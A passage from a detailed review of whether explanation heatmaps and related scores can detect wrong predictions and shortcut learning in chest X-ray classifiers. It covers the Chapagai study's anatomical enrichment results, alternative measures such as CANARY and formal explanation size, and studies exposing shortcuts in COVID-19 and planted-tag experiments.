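The loss came from enrichment's weight of −0.071 at NIH. Among NIH flags with the same margin and mirror agreement, an increase of one standard deviation in enrichment lowered the odds that the flag was correct by about 7%. In Hanoi, flags with higher enrichment were more often correct, so the negative weight lowered the scores of flags that deserved more trust. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the formula with labels from Hanoi, the weight became +0.348, which raises the odds by about 42% per standard deviation. They describe this as a reversal between hospitals and warn that a check calibrated before installation can do harm afterwards.

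"Reversal" is a strong word for this result, because the NIH AUROC of 0.484 is barely below chance and its interval includes 0.5. In one of the two models, the data mainly show a change from almost no relation at NIH to a modest one in Hanoi.

Most of that change probably comes from which findings the model flagged, because within individual findings the median AUROC only rose from 0.51 at NIH to 0.53 in Hanoi. In Hanoi, the model flagged infiltration 195 times, but only 58 of the X-rays have it, so at least 137 of those flags were wrong. The infiltration flags had a low median enrichment of 1.334, compared with 1.938 for enlarged heart flags. Enlarged heart flags made up 15% of all flags in Hanoi, up from 3% at NIH. If most of these heart flags were correct, pooling them with the infiltration flags would make high enrichment look like a sign of correctness, as with findings A and B in the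 earlier example.

Chapagai and colleagues also think that case mix explains much of the change, and they mention label quality and the way each hospital takes its X-rays as other possible causes. They point out that AUROC also rose for LIME and SHAP with DenseNet-121, from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi for LIME and from 0.454 to 0.556 for SHAP. Grad-CAM itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Case mix could still explain the change, because all three methods explained flags with the same mix of findings.

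Whatever the cause, an automatic monitor that applies one rule to every finding will behave differently at hospitals with a different mix of findings, and nobody knows that mix in advance. Signals other than heatmaps have this problem too. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121's margin alone detected errors best, with an AUROC of 0.685. Adding mirror agreement with its NIH weight lowered this to 0.669, and then adding enrichment lowered it to 0.646.

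Even with weights refitted on local labels, enrichment still brought no reliable improvement in AUROC for flags at any site with either model. For DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi, the change was +0.0091 (−0.0080 to 0.0240).

### Missed findings are a partial exception

Among the findings that DenseNet-121 did not flag, missed findings tended to have more concentrated heatmaps than correct negatives. The error-detection AUROC, which treats low enrichment as the sign of an error, was therefore below 0.5 at all three sites, at 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. In Hanoi, a missed finding had higher enrichment than a correct negative in about 78% of pairs.

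Chapagai and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a near miss, in which the model found evidence in the chest but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin already reflects how close the model came, and on its own it detected DenseNet-121's missed findings with AUROCs between 0.697 and 0.842. With weights from NIH, enrichment therefore added at most 0.0018 for this model and 0.0076 for the transformer.

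Refitting the weights with local labels produced larger gains:

| Model and site | Gain for missed findings (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | +0.052 (0.028 to 0.078) |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | +0.030 (0.020 to 0.041) |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | +0.024 (0.018 to 0.029) |

These are the study's only substantial improvements from heatmaps, and they come from an analysis that Chapagai and colleagues added after the planned one. They also depend on the site. DenseNet-121's weight for enrichment was −0.01 at NIH, −0.50 at Stanford and −0.71 in Hanoi, so a vendor could not have set it beforehand.

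The largest gain came where confidence was worst at detecting errors. The transformer's margin had an AUROC of only 0.585 for missed findings at Stanford, and unsuitable thresholds are a likely reason. DenseNet-121 had the same difficulty there, missing about 190 of 220 enlarged hearts and 120 of 121 cases of oedema, which together make up about half of its 595 misses. If a threshold is far too high for a hospital's X-rays, many missed cases fall well below it and look like confident negatives. Enrichment may then help partly by compensating for the bad threshold, or by picking out findings that the model often misses at that hospital.

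Setting a new threshold for each finding would address the problem directly. Both this and refitting the weight for enrichment need labeled local cases. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using such cases for thresholds and confidence scores. Their advice is sensible but unproven, because they did not test how much of the gain from heatmaps would remain afterwards.

### Could noisy labels have hidden a useful signal?

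The NIH labels come from radiology reports and can be unreliable. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 X-rays for each label and accepted any finding that was plausibly there. By this lenient standard, the label was correct for only 70% of the X-rays labeled as showing an enlarged heart and only 14% of those labeled as showing emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue. Most of the other X-rays labeled emphysema showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin. Of the X-rays labeled normal, 76% looked normal. Reports often leave out findings that the referring doctor already knows about, and a report may say only that nothing has changed.

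Some of the NIH flags that count as wrong must therefore be right, and their heatmaps would look like those of correct flags. A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of supposedly correct flags that are really wrong, and *b* the share of supposedly wrong flags that are really correct. If the labeling mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the score, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

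With *a* and *b* both at 20%, a true AUROC of 0.54 for enrichment would appear as 0.524, and a true AUROC of 0.74 for confidence would appear as 0.644. This noise shrinks both scores' distance from 0.5 by the same proportion, so it can't explain why confidence did better. It also can't push a useful score below 0.5 unless *a* and *b* add up to more than 1. Real labeling mistakes are less uniform, because radiologists are more likely to report obvious disease than subtle disease, and this could favour one score over the other.

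Chapagai and colleagues reply that the labels at both outside sites are the consensus of several radiologists. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, report that two radiologists disagreed substantially with the public labels for CheXpert, Stanford's dataset, but software had taken those labels from reports. With consensus labels, enrichment was still close to chance in three of the four combinations of model and outside site. The Stanford sample is small, with only 10 X-rays showing a lung lesion and 16 showing a pneumothorax, so the study provides little evidence about either finding there.

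### How far the negative result reaches

Chapagai and colleagues studied only one kind of change, a move between hospitals, and both of their models learned from the same hospital. Such a move is a demanding test because X-rays can differ noticeably between sources. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to recognise which of four public datasets an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right, even though all the images showed the same view. But models can also become unreliable without moving to a new hospital. Rafferty and Rajan found worse performance for under-represented age and sex groups, and a hospital may change its scanners or its patients over time. Heatmaps might be more or less useful in those situations.

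The preprint had not been peer reviewed. Its code, trained weights and thresholds are public, so other researchers can check the analysis, but no response or independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest thing to outside support is the audit by Zain and colleagues, who used other models on X-rays from Hanoi and also concluded that overlap between a heatmap and an abnormality is not evidence of a correct diagnosis. But they did not compare heatmaps with confidence.

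The most important limit is that enrichment measures only how strongly a heatmap concentrates on the chest, and a radiologist would look for much more. If a model flags pneumothorax, a heatmap that marks the middle of the heart can have enrichment as high as one that marks the edge of the lung, where the air would be. A radiologist would object only to the heatmap over the heart.

Chest drains, the shortcut described earlier, are a more realistic case. Oakden-Rayner found drains in 80% of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax, often with no other visible sign of the condition. Since the drain lies over the chest, a heatmap that marked it would get a high enrichment. This check would therefore miss the shortcut, although a radiologist could recognise the drain immediately.

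The study therefore leaves open whether judging the exact location would expose more errors, though any improvement would probably be limited. Nearly a third of DenseNet-121's correct flags at Stanford had a heatmap peak outside the abnormality, so a strict location check would reject many correct flags. Zain and colleagues found that flags with the wrong label tended to have heatmaps on real abnormalities, so a location check could miss these errors. But neither study measured how often a radiologist who looked closely at the heatmap would be right to reject the flag. Chapagai and colleagues had no radiologists judge heatmaps, and accept that they cannot say how readers would use them at a new hospital. They also accept that other statistics from the same explanations might do better than enrichment, and suggest one based on the disagreement between explanation methods, which was large in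 their data.

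## Can other measurements taken from explanations detect errors?

Anatomical enrichment reduces a heatmap to a single number, but it did not help Chapagai and colleagues find wrong flags. Researchers have proposed several other measurements, some taken from heatmaps and some from other kinds of explanation. A hospital needs one that works without the diagnosis, finds errors that the model's confidence misses, and still works on medical images from a new site. The proposal with the most striking results requires the diagnosis.

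### A score that needs the diagnosis

Tjoa, Khok and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Classification Confidence using Heatmap-based eXplainable AI*, added each heatmap to the image it explained, ran the model again on the sum, and scored how much this helped the model towards the right answer. On chest X-rays of pneumonia patients and healthy people, the scores of correct and wrong predictions were clearly separated. They proposed using the score to indicate whether a prediction is correct.

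For a model with two classes, the score is

score = (change in the output for the true class) − (change in the output for the other class),

where the outputs are the model's raw values before it converts them to probabilities. Since the formula contains the true class, nobody can calculate the score for a new patient.

The formula can also produce a gap when the heatmaps contain no information about errors, because each heatmap explains the class that the model predicted, which may not be the true one. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia for two X-rays, and adding the heatmap has exactly the same effect on both:

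| True class | Change in pneumonia output | Change in healthy output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (correct prediction) | +6 | −4 | 6 − (−4) = 10 |
| Healthy (wrong prediction) | +6 | −4 | −4 − 6 = −10 |

The scores differ only because the true class determines which change counts as positive. Tjoa and colleagues mention the match between predicted and true class as a possible reason for the gap. They also argue that the scores would be random if the heatmaps held no information, but the example contradicts this claim.

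With many classes, the formula averages the changes over all classes except the true one. A rise in the output for a wrongly predicted class therefore barely lowers the score on photographs with 1,000 possible labels, but lowers it by the full amount when there are only two classes. This may partly explain why the gap was smaller on photographs.

Tjoa and colleagues suggest using the score to catch human labelling errors. When a person labels a new X-ray, a score on the wrong side of the gap suggests that the label is wrong. But with two classes, such a score mostly means that the label and the model's prediction disagree, which anyone can see by comparing the two.

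A version without the true class could measure how much the heatmap strengthens the predicted class, which is the same for both X-rays in the table. A fair test would have to compare correct flags with wrong flags, because the model's answer alone can already help to identify errors. The better of the two main pneumonia networks flagged all 390 test patients with pneumonia and, judging from its precision, about 125 of the 234 healthy people, so all its errors were wrong flags.

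### The size of a formal explanation

A formal explanation is a set of pixels that, if kept fixed, guarantees the model's answer cannot change, even if all the other pixels change by up to a set amount. It does not estimate how important each pixel is. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster way to find such explanations. The method tests whether pixels can be allowed to change, individually or in batches, using a mathematical proof to check that the answer would stay the same. The pixels that it cannot allow to change form the explanation, and the number of them, called the explanation size, does not depend on the true label.

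A model with three input pixels shows why the size might reveal errors. Suppose changing the first pixel by the permitted amount can lower the model's margin by 0.4, the second by 0.2 and the third by 0.1. The program first tests whether it can release the third pixel, which has the least influence. The model's answer changes if the margin falls below zero.

| Margin | Pixels released | Explanation size |
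|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 3 |
| 0.25 | Third | 2 |
| 0.35 | Second and third | 1 |
| 0.75 | All | 0 |

Predictions close to the threshold need large explanations and are often wrong. In this simple model, however, the size of an explanation is only a coarser measure of the prediction's distance from the threshold. In a real network, a pixel's influence depends on the image, so two predictions with equal confidence can have explanations of different sizes. That difference may or may not help to detect errors.

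On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, explanations from a small network averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. Wu, Li and colleagues then took 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions from MNIST and the same numbers from a traffic sign dataset. They describe explanation size as competitive with the model's confidence, measured as its maximum probability, on both datasets. Simple classifiers that used both measures identified whether a prediction was correct 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%. They give no accuracy for a classifier that used confidence alone, so it is unclear whether adding explanation size helps.

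Explanation sizes also changed when Wu, Li and colleagues altered the digits slightly to mislead the network. Even correct predictions on the altered digits needed 466 pixels on average, more than wrong predictions on the original ones. A cut-off chosen on the original digits would therefore reject many correct predictions on the altered ones. Such alterations are a harsher test than moving a model to a new hospital, but they show that a cut-off may not work on other images even if sizes differ greatly between correct and wrong predictions on the original ones.

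This test would be hard to run on a chest X-ray model. Even the faster method took about 250 seconds on average for one traffic sign image of 32 by 32 pixels on a small convolutional network. An X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels has 100 times as many pixels, and DenseNet-121 is a far larger network, which makes each proof harder.

### Unfamiliar images are not the same as wrong predictions

Explanation size did better at out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting images unlike the training data. When Wu, Li and colleagues gave a digit classifier photographs and traffic signs, explanation size separated these from real digits with AUROCs of 93% and 98%, higher than those for maximum probability.

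*GAIA* (2023) describes an explanation-based method for the same task. The method computes the kind of gradients Grad-CAM uses to build its maps, which measure how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its internal grids. It then measures how abnormal these gradients are and combines the results into one unfamiliarity score. It doesn't require the true label or any change to the model, so a hospital could in principle run it on each new X-ray.

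A detector of unfamiliar images may not detect the model's errors. A large pneumothorax may be obvious on an X-ray from a new scanner, and the model can mistake a collapsed lung for pneumonia on a familiar-looking X-ray. Suppose a hospital has 50 flags from an old scanner and 50 from a new one, and the detector always identifies images from the new scanner. If 20 flags from each scanner are wrong, the detector's AUROC is 1 for unfamiliar images but 0.5 for errors. If 30 of the new scanner's flags are wrong and the old scanner still has 20 wrong, the AUROC for errors rises only to 0.60.

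Experiments on photographs confirm that the two tasks differ. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 20 scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and averaged their error-detection AUROCs over 77 sets of degraded or otherwise unusual images. For a vision transformer, maximum probability reached 0.854. ViM, a method designed to spot unfamiliar images, reached 0.707, and two others that measure the distance to the training data reached 0.494 and 0.423, where guessing would give 0.5.

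Warnings about unfamiliar images can still be useful. A hospital would want to know if someone had given a chest model a knee X-ray, whatever the model's output. But DenseNet-121 ranked the Hanoi X-rays more accurately than those from the training hospital, so a warning that they were unfamiliar would have helped little in deciding which flags to doubt.

### Scores that repeat the model's confidence

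A score can detect errors well by itself and still be useless to someone who already has the model's confidence. Suppose that 80 of 100 high-confidence flags are correct, but only 40 of 100 low-confidence flags are. A new score that is 1 for every high-confidence flag and 0 for every low-confidence flag has an error-detection AUROC of 0.71. But all flags within each group have the same score, so someone who already knows whether confidence is high or low learns nothing more from it.

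Shin and Kim found a real case of this. Before giving an answer, their vision transformer represents each image as 768 numbers, called features. Confidence reduces these to one number. For any given image, a small change in the features affects confidence only if part of the change lies along one particular direction, so changes confined to the other 767 directions leave confidence almost the same. Those directions can hold a lot of information that confidence leaves out, as the layout of a heatmap can, but that information may have nothing to do with errors.

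To find out which part does, they varied how a score measures the distance between an image's features and those of the training images. The most important choice was whether to compare the image with all training images or only with those of its predicted class. Using only the predicted class raised the AUROC of the distance scores by 5.6 percentage points, but the gain was only about 0.2 points once they combined the scores with confidence. Apparently, a model is confident largely because an image is close to others of the predicted class, so most of the improvement repeated information already in the confidence score.

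One part of the features did add something. Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. The remainder is called the residual. CANARY then finds the distance from the new image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A large distance means that the image is unusual for its class in ways that the main directions do not capture. The last step combines this with confidence:

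combined score = *w* × ln(*c*) + (1 − *w*) × ln(*r*).

Here *c* and *r* are the ranks, from 0 to 1, of the image's confidence and the typicality of its residual relative to correct predictions on validation images. Shin and Kim chose *w* on ordinary photographs and used the same value for the unusual ones. The table shows the average AUROC on the 77 sets for three networks.

| Network | Confidence | Combined score | Gain |
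|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

All three average gains are below 0.011, a level Chapagai and colleagues treated as negligible for enrichment. CANARY's advantage is that it rarely does harm. It matched or beat confidence in 379 of 385 comparisons and never lowered the AUROC by more than 0.0002, whereas enrichment lowered it by 0.0233 in Hanoi.

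Gains were larger where confidence alone did worse, which seems promising for chest X-rays, where confidence reached only 0.61 to 0.69 among flags. But CANARY doesn't always help when confidence does poorly. On degraded images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, confidence scored about 0.79 and CANARY added at most 0.0044, because the residuals of the two convolutional networks contained almost no information about errors.

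Shin and Kim leave medical images to future work. They also acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch a confident error if the image looks typical of the wrong class. It may therefore miss the error when a model confidently labels a collapsed lung as pneumonia because the image looks like typical pneumonia.

Enrichment was almost unrelated to confidence for flagged findings, so redundancy with confidence does not explain why enrichment failed for them. Redundancy is a better explanation for findings that DenseNet-121 did not flag, where Chapagai and colleagues found rank correlations of −0.36 to −0.50 between enrichment and confidence.

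### Explanations made of words

An explanation can also consist of features that people can name. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They gave each category the same number of visual concepts, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel. The program ranks the concepts of all categories by how well they match the image. If each category has ten concepts, it keeps the top ten. Confidence is the share of these that belong to the predicted category, so if the prediction is "camel" and seven of the ten are camel concepts, confidence is 0.7. A second version gives more weight to concepts near the top.

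In one example, CLIP confidently mistakes a ship near a road for a car. The best-matching concepts include "four wheels", which describes cars, but also "cargo area" and "trailer", which describe trucks. This mixture lowers the concept-based confidence and suggests that the road misled the model.

The table gives error-detection AUROCs for one version of CLIP. EuroSAT and RESISC45 contain satellite and aerial images. The middle column shows results for a simpler method, which averages the matches for each category's concepts and then uses maximum probability.

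| Images | Category names only | Averaged concepts | Ranked concepts, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.890 |
| ImageNet | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.809 |
| EuroSAT | 0.764 | 0.739 | 0.776 |
| RESISC45 | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.782 |

Ranking the concepts is at best slightly better than the best alternative in each row. Nguyen and colleagues instead emphasise that fewer errors receive high confidence. With a cut-off that accepts 95% of correct predictions, 71% of the errors on EuroSAT also passed, compared with 80% when CLIP used only category names. On RESISC45, however, 86% of errors passed with the unweighted version, compared with 80% with category names.

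These comparisons also mix two effects, because the concepts change CLIP's answers as well as its confidence. On EuroSAT, accuracy rose from 41% to 50%, so the methods had different errors to detect. Nguyen and colleagues did not combine the concept score with ordinary confidence, and they tested no medical images.

Concepts could still suit radiology better than enrichment does. For pneumothorax, the list of concepts might include a visible lung edge and the absence of lung markings beyond it, but not a chest drain. If the model flagged a pneumothorax because of the drain, the flag might then get a low score even though its heatmap lies on the chest. This would work only if the model recognised each concept in the image rather than inferring it from the diagnosis, which is doubtful for some of the medical vision-language models described earlier.

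### Combining explanations with confidence to defer

A hospital could use any of these scores to decide which cases the model handles and which go to a radiologist. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of vision-language models on brain MRI, describes a mammography system in which the model handles high-confidence cases and radiologists read the rest. Chapagai and colleagues cite one study that bases the decision on both explanation quality and confidence. That study used only one dataset, so it could not show whether the rule would work at a different hospital.

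Such a rule can fail even if the model behaves as before. *Answer or Defer?* points out that designers fit deferral methods on data that resemble the intended use, and that decisions based on predicted probabilities shift when the balance of classes changes. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If 30% of patients have pneumonia, about 77% of flags are correct, and a hospital might accept them without a second reading. If only 5% have pneumonia, about 30% of flags are correct, but the rule would still accept them.

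Adding a score from the explanation does not remove this problem, and it introduces another weight that may be wrong at the new site, as the weight for enrichment was in Hanoi.

### What a useful score would need

| Measurement | Works without the diagnosis | Compared with confidence | Medical images | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical enrichment | Yes | Adds nothing for flags | Yes | Yes, harmful in one case |
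| Effect of adding the heatmap | No | No | Yes | No |
| Explanation size | Yes | Competitive alone, added value unknown | No | No |
| CANARY's residual | Yes | Adds slightly | No | No |
| Ranked concepts | Yes | Similar or slightly better alone, added value unknown | No | No |

The results for CANARY suggest comparing each heatmap with heatmaps from earlier correct flags for the same finding. A pneumothorax heatmap over the middle of the heart can have high enrichment, but it would look unusual beside heatmaps from correct pneumothorax flags. For networks like DenseNet-121, dividing the class activation map by its total would also remove much of the overlap with the model's confidence, because that total is the model's score apart from a constant.

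Even this might not find many errors. Heatmaps for wrong flags often mark real abnormalities or the finding's usual location, so they may look like heatmaps for correct flags. Grad-CAM also discards some of the information that CANARY uses. It adds up the weighted channels, so changes that cancel out in the sum don't appear in the heatmap. A score based directly on the network's features could detect these changes, but it would be harder to show to a radiologist.

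Chapagai and colleagues themselves suggest using disagreement between explanation methods, which also needs no diagnosis. But methods can disagree because one of them works poorly with the network, as Grad-CAM did with the transformer, and that disagreement would be high for both correct and wrong flags. A test would therefore have to compare wrong flags with correct flags of the same finding and similar confidence, to see whether disagreement is higher for the wrong ones.

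Developers would then have to set the score's weight at the training hospital and test it unchanged at several others. They should report the largest loss as well as the average gain, because a hospital without labelled cases can't tell whether it will see a gain or a loss.

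## Does a plausible heatmap show that a model has learned the disease and will generalise?

Even if one heatmap is a poor guide to whether one flag is right, hundreds of them might still show what a model has learned. Before release, a developer can check whether they mark the disease or something else. But a model whose heatmaps mark the disease may still not work at other hospitals.

Checking the heatmap is meant to catch shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features such as chest drains, which Oakden-Rayner found in 80% of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases with a drain but only 40% of cases without one. On the NIH images, it would detect 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of all cases. In an emergency department, where patients still need the diagnosis and nobody has a drain yet, it would detect 40%. Heatmaps might reveal the problem if they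 kept marking the drain, but a test on other NIH X-rays would not, since drains are just as common there.

Shortcut learning is widespread. A review one year into the COVID-19 pandemic found a lack of radiology models fit for clinical use, and in 2025 *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* named shortcut learning as a major reason. Typical shortcuts include the patient's position and text on the image, and adding more training data does not necessarily help.

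### How heatmaps helped to expose the COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model to find out what it had learned. Like the original developers, they took positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from the NIH dataset. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

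DeGrave and colleagues' DenseNet-121 did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A model trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first collection. Simpler networks did not narrow the gap. The gap persisted when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in how the hospitals defined a case did not explain it.

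They then drew heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses many reference images instead of one. Some heatmaps marked the lungs. Many also marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues used these heatmaps to choose experiments. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the patient without the disease, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the patient with it. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging from the *p*-values, only four raised the uninfected patient's score as much as the marker did, and none lowered the infected patient's score as much. In another patient's X-ray, moving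 the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 collection, raised the log odds by 6.57.

This is the best case for heatmaps. The test in a new region showed that the model generalised badly but not why. The heatmaps highlighted particular features, and changing those features confirmed that the model used them. A developer who knows the cause can collect better data or remove the markers.

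Heatmaps may also expose a shortcut that a test at another hospital misses. If drains are equally common among pneumothorax patients at both hospitals, the model in the earlier example will detect 80% of cases at each and appear to generalise. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a model could use either as a shortcut there too. They concluded that only a minority of their model's performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, and that models should have to be explainable before they are used clinically.

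Their investigation was easier because they already knew that the model failed elsewhere and that its training images came from sources with visibly different markers. A developer may not have this information.

### Finding a shortcut that researchers planted

Researchers can measure how well heatmaps expose shortcuts by adding one to the training images. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner did this in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023), using CheXpert X-rays and models that detect an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area at the bottom of the image. The shortcut appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with an enlarged heart and in none of the others.

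The test images contained the shortcut in the same proportion as the training images. Classification therefore improved as the shortcut became more common, and the AUROC was almost 1 when every image of an enlarged heart contained the shortcut. Choosing a model by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the worst one.

Sun and colleagues measured what share of the shortcut's pixels lay in the brightest 10% of the heatmap. If a tag covers 200 pixels and 150 of them are in that top tenth, the score is 0.75. They also compared heatmaps of the same X-ray with and without the shortcut. The two heatmaps should differ if the model relies on the shortcut. Both measures used only X-rays where adding the shortcut changed the model's answer, so it clearly mattered.

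| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SHAP | Best of the five methods applied to an ordinary network; very good on tags, weak on bright lines |
| LIME | Behind SHAP |
| Gifsplanation, which redraws the X-ray to change the prediction | Behind SHAP |
| Grad-CAM | Poor |
| Guided Backpropagation | Poor; marked the shortcut about as much when the model did not use it |
| Attri-Net | Best balance overall; the only method that marked the bright lines recognisably |

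Attri-Net is a different kind of model that first produces a map for each finding and then calculates its prediction from the maps. Grad-CAM did poorly even though it had passed the weight-randomisation tests described earlier, so a heatmap can depend on the model's weights and still fail to mark the feature that changed the answer.

Attri-Net can also produce one picture that summarises the features the model uses to detect a finding. *Attri-Net* (2024) reports a later experiment in which the planted text "CXR-ROOM1" was legible in the picture for an enlarged heart. The text disappeared after the researchers trained the model with guidance on which parts of the image to use. A single summary picture is easier to check than hundreds of heatmaps, but the text's disappearance does not by itself prove that the model no longer responds to it.

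### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not suspect it, while Sun and colleagues had known where to look for the tag. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis on knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They trained some of the networks on images in which one class always had a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

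They counted a network as relying on a shortcut only if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the associated class. For a clean network, the figure had to be below 10% for every class and shortcut. They then measured how similar the heatmaps were to each other, or to an ideal heatmap that marks only the shortcut, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

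| Method | Similarity to the ideal heatmap when the network uses the tag | Similarity to the ideal heatmap when the network ignores the tag | Similarity between the two networks' heatmaps when the image has no tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
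| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The scores in the first column are high, and Guided Backpropagation's are the highest, but those in the second column are not much lower. A tag therefore often stands out on the heatmap of a network that ignores it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient even scored higher for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). A developer who trusted such a heatmap could discard a sound model. Guided Backpropagation traces outlines, so it will mark a tag whether or not the network uses it. This explains why it did well on this measure and badly in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

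The third column covers images without the tag. On the scale that Adebayo and colleagues use, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the two networks' heatmaps did look different for three of the four methods. But the difference does not reveal the tag, because the tag is not in the image. Arun and colleagues also found that retraining alone can change a network's heatmaps this much, and a developer has no clean copy of the model to compare it with.

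The developer would therefore have to come across an image with the tag. If 1% of X-rays have it, someone who inspects 50 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no tags. Even a developer who knows what to look for may miss the shortcut if it is the blurred background, which the heatmap methods did not reliably reveal.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For models that relied on a shortcut, the median was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not participants had been warned about shortcuts. The heatmaps apparently made people less confident in a bad model but did not lead them to reject it. The median fell to 2 only for people who had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures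 how much a model relies on a concept the user names.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), reports that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's reliance on a shortcut, but that people often cannot see it. Software might therefore detect some shortcuts that a person looking through heatmaps would miss.

### Shortcuts with no place of their own

A tag in the corner is the easiest shortcut to see on a heatmap, because it lies where no disease could be. A chest drain is harder to see as a shortcut because it runs over the lung, and a single Grad-CAM cell can easily cover both a piece of the drain and the lung edge that a radiologist would look for. The highlighted patch looks plausible whichever of the two the model used.

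Other shortcuts affect the entire image. Hospitals process X-rays differently, for instance, and one hospital's images may have more contrast. Imagine a model for an enlarged heart that only measures the average contrast and flags an X-ray if the average is above 2.5. The table shows the contrast in four equally large areas of an X-ray, processed in two ways:

| Area | Ordinary processing | Higher-contrast processing |
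|---|---|---|
| Edge of the heart | 4 | 6 |
| Lung | 2 | 3 |
| Shoulder | 1 | 1.5 |
| Background | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2 (no flag) | 3 (flag) |

This model's class activation map is the contrast in each area. For both versions, half of the map's total falls on the edge of the heart, where a radiologist would look. After the software scales the colours, the two heatmaps are identical. Yet the model's answer depends only on the processing, not on the size of the heart.

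Heatmaps show how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output, but this model's error was in what it measured there. The same can happen with real models, though they are more complicated. DeGrave and colleagues found that their heatmaps also marked the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19. They attributed this to differences in the patient's position and the direction of the beam. If the finding had been an enlarged heart, the same heatmaps would not have raised suspicion.

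Such shortcuts exist in widely used data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut in a dataset. If a network can separate positive images from negative ones, its shortcut is present. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method examines the training data and needs no heatmap, but someone has to think of a possible shortcut before training a network to detect it.

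### Making the heatmap better without making the model better

If bad heatmaps are a symptom of poor generalisation, then training that corrects one should usually improve the other. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) started from this assumption in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They gave networks a mask during training that marked the relevant part of each image, and tested five ways of making the network use it:

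- Masked training scrambles the pixels outside the mask, so that the network never sees them properly.
- ActDiff shows the network both the scrambled and the original image and penalises differences between its internal responses to them.
- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell from those responses whether the image was scrambled, and trains the first to prevent this.
- GradMask and RRR ("right for the right reasons") penalise the network when pixels outside the mask influence its output, so they train the heatmap almost directly.

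The first experiment used artificial images in which the network had to count crosses. A small box in one corner indicated the correct answer during training, but its meaning was reversed in the test. The ordinary network relied on the box and got an AUROC of 0. In this experiment, better heatmaps went with better generalisation, as one would hope when the shortcut has its own place in the image.

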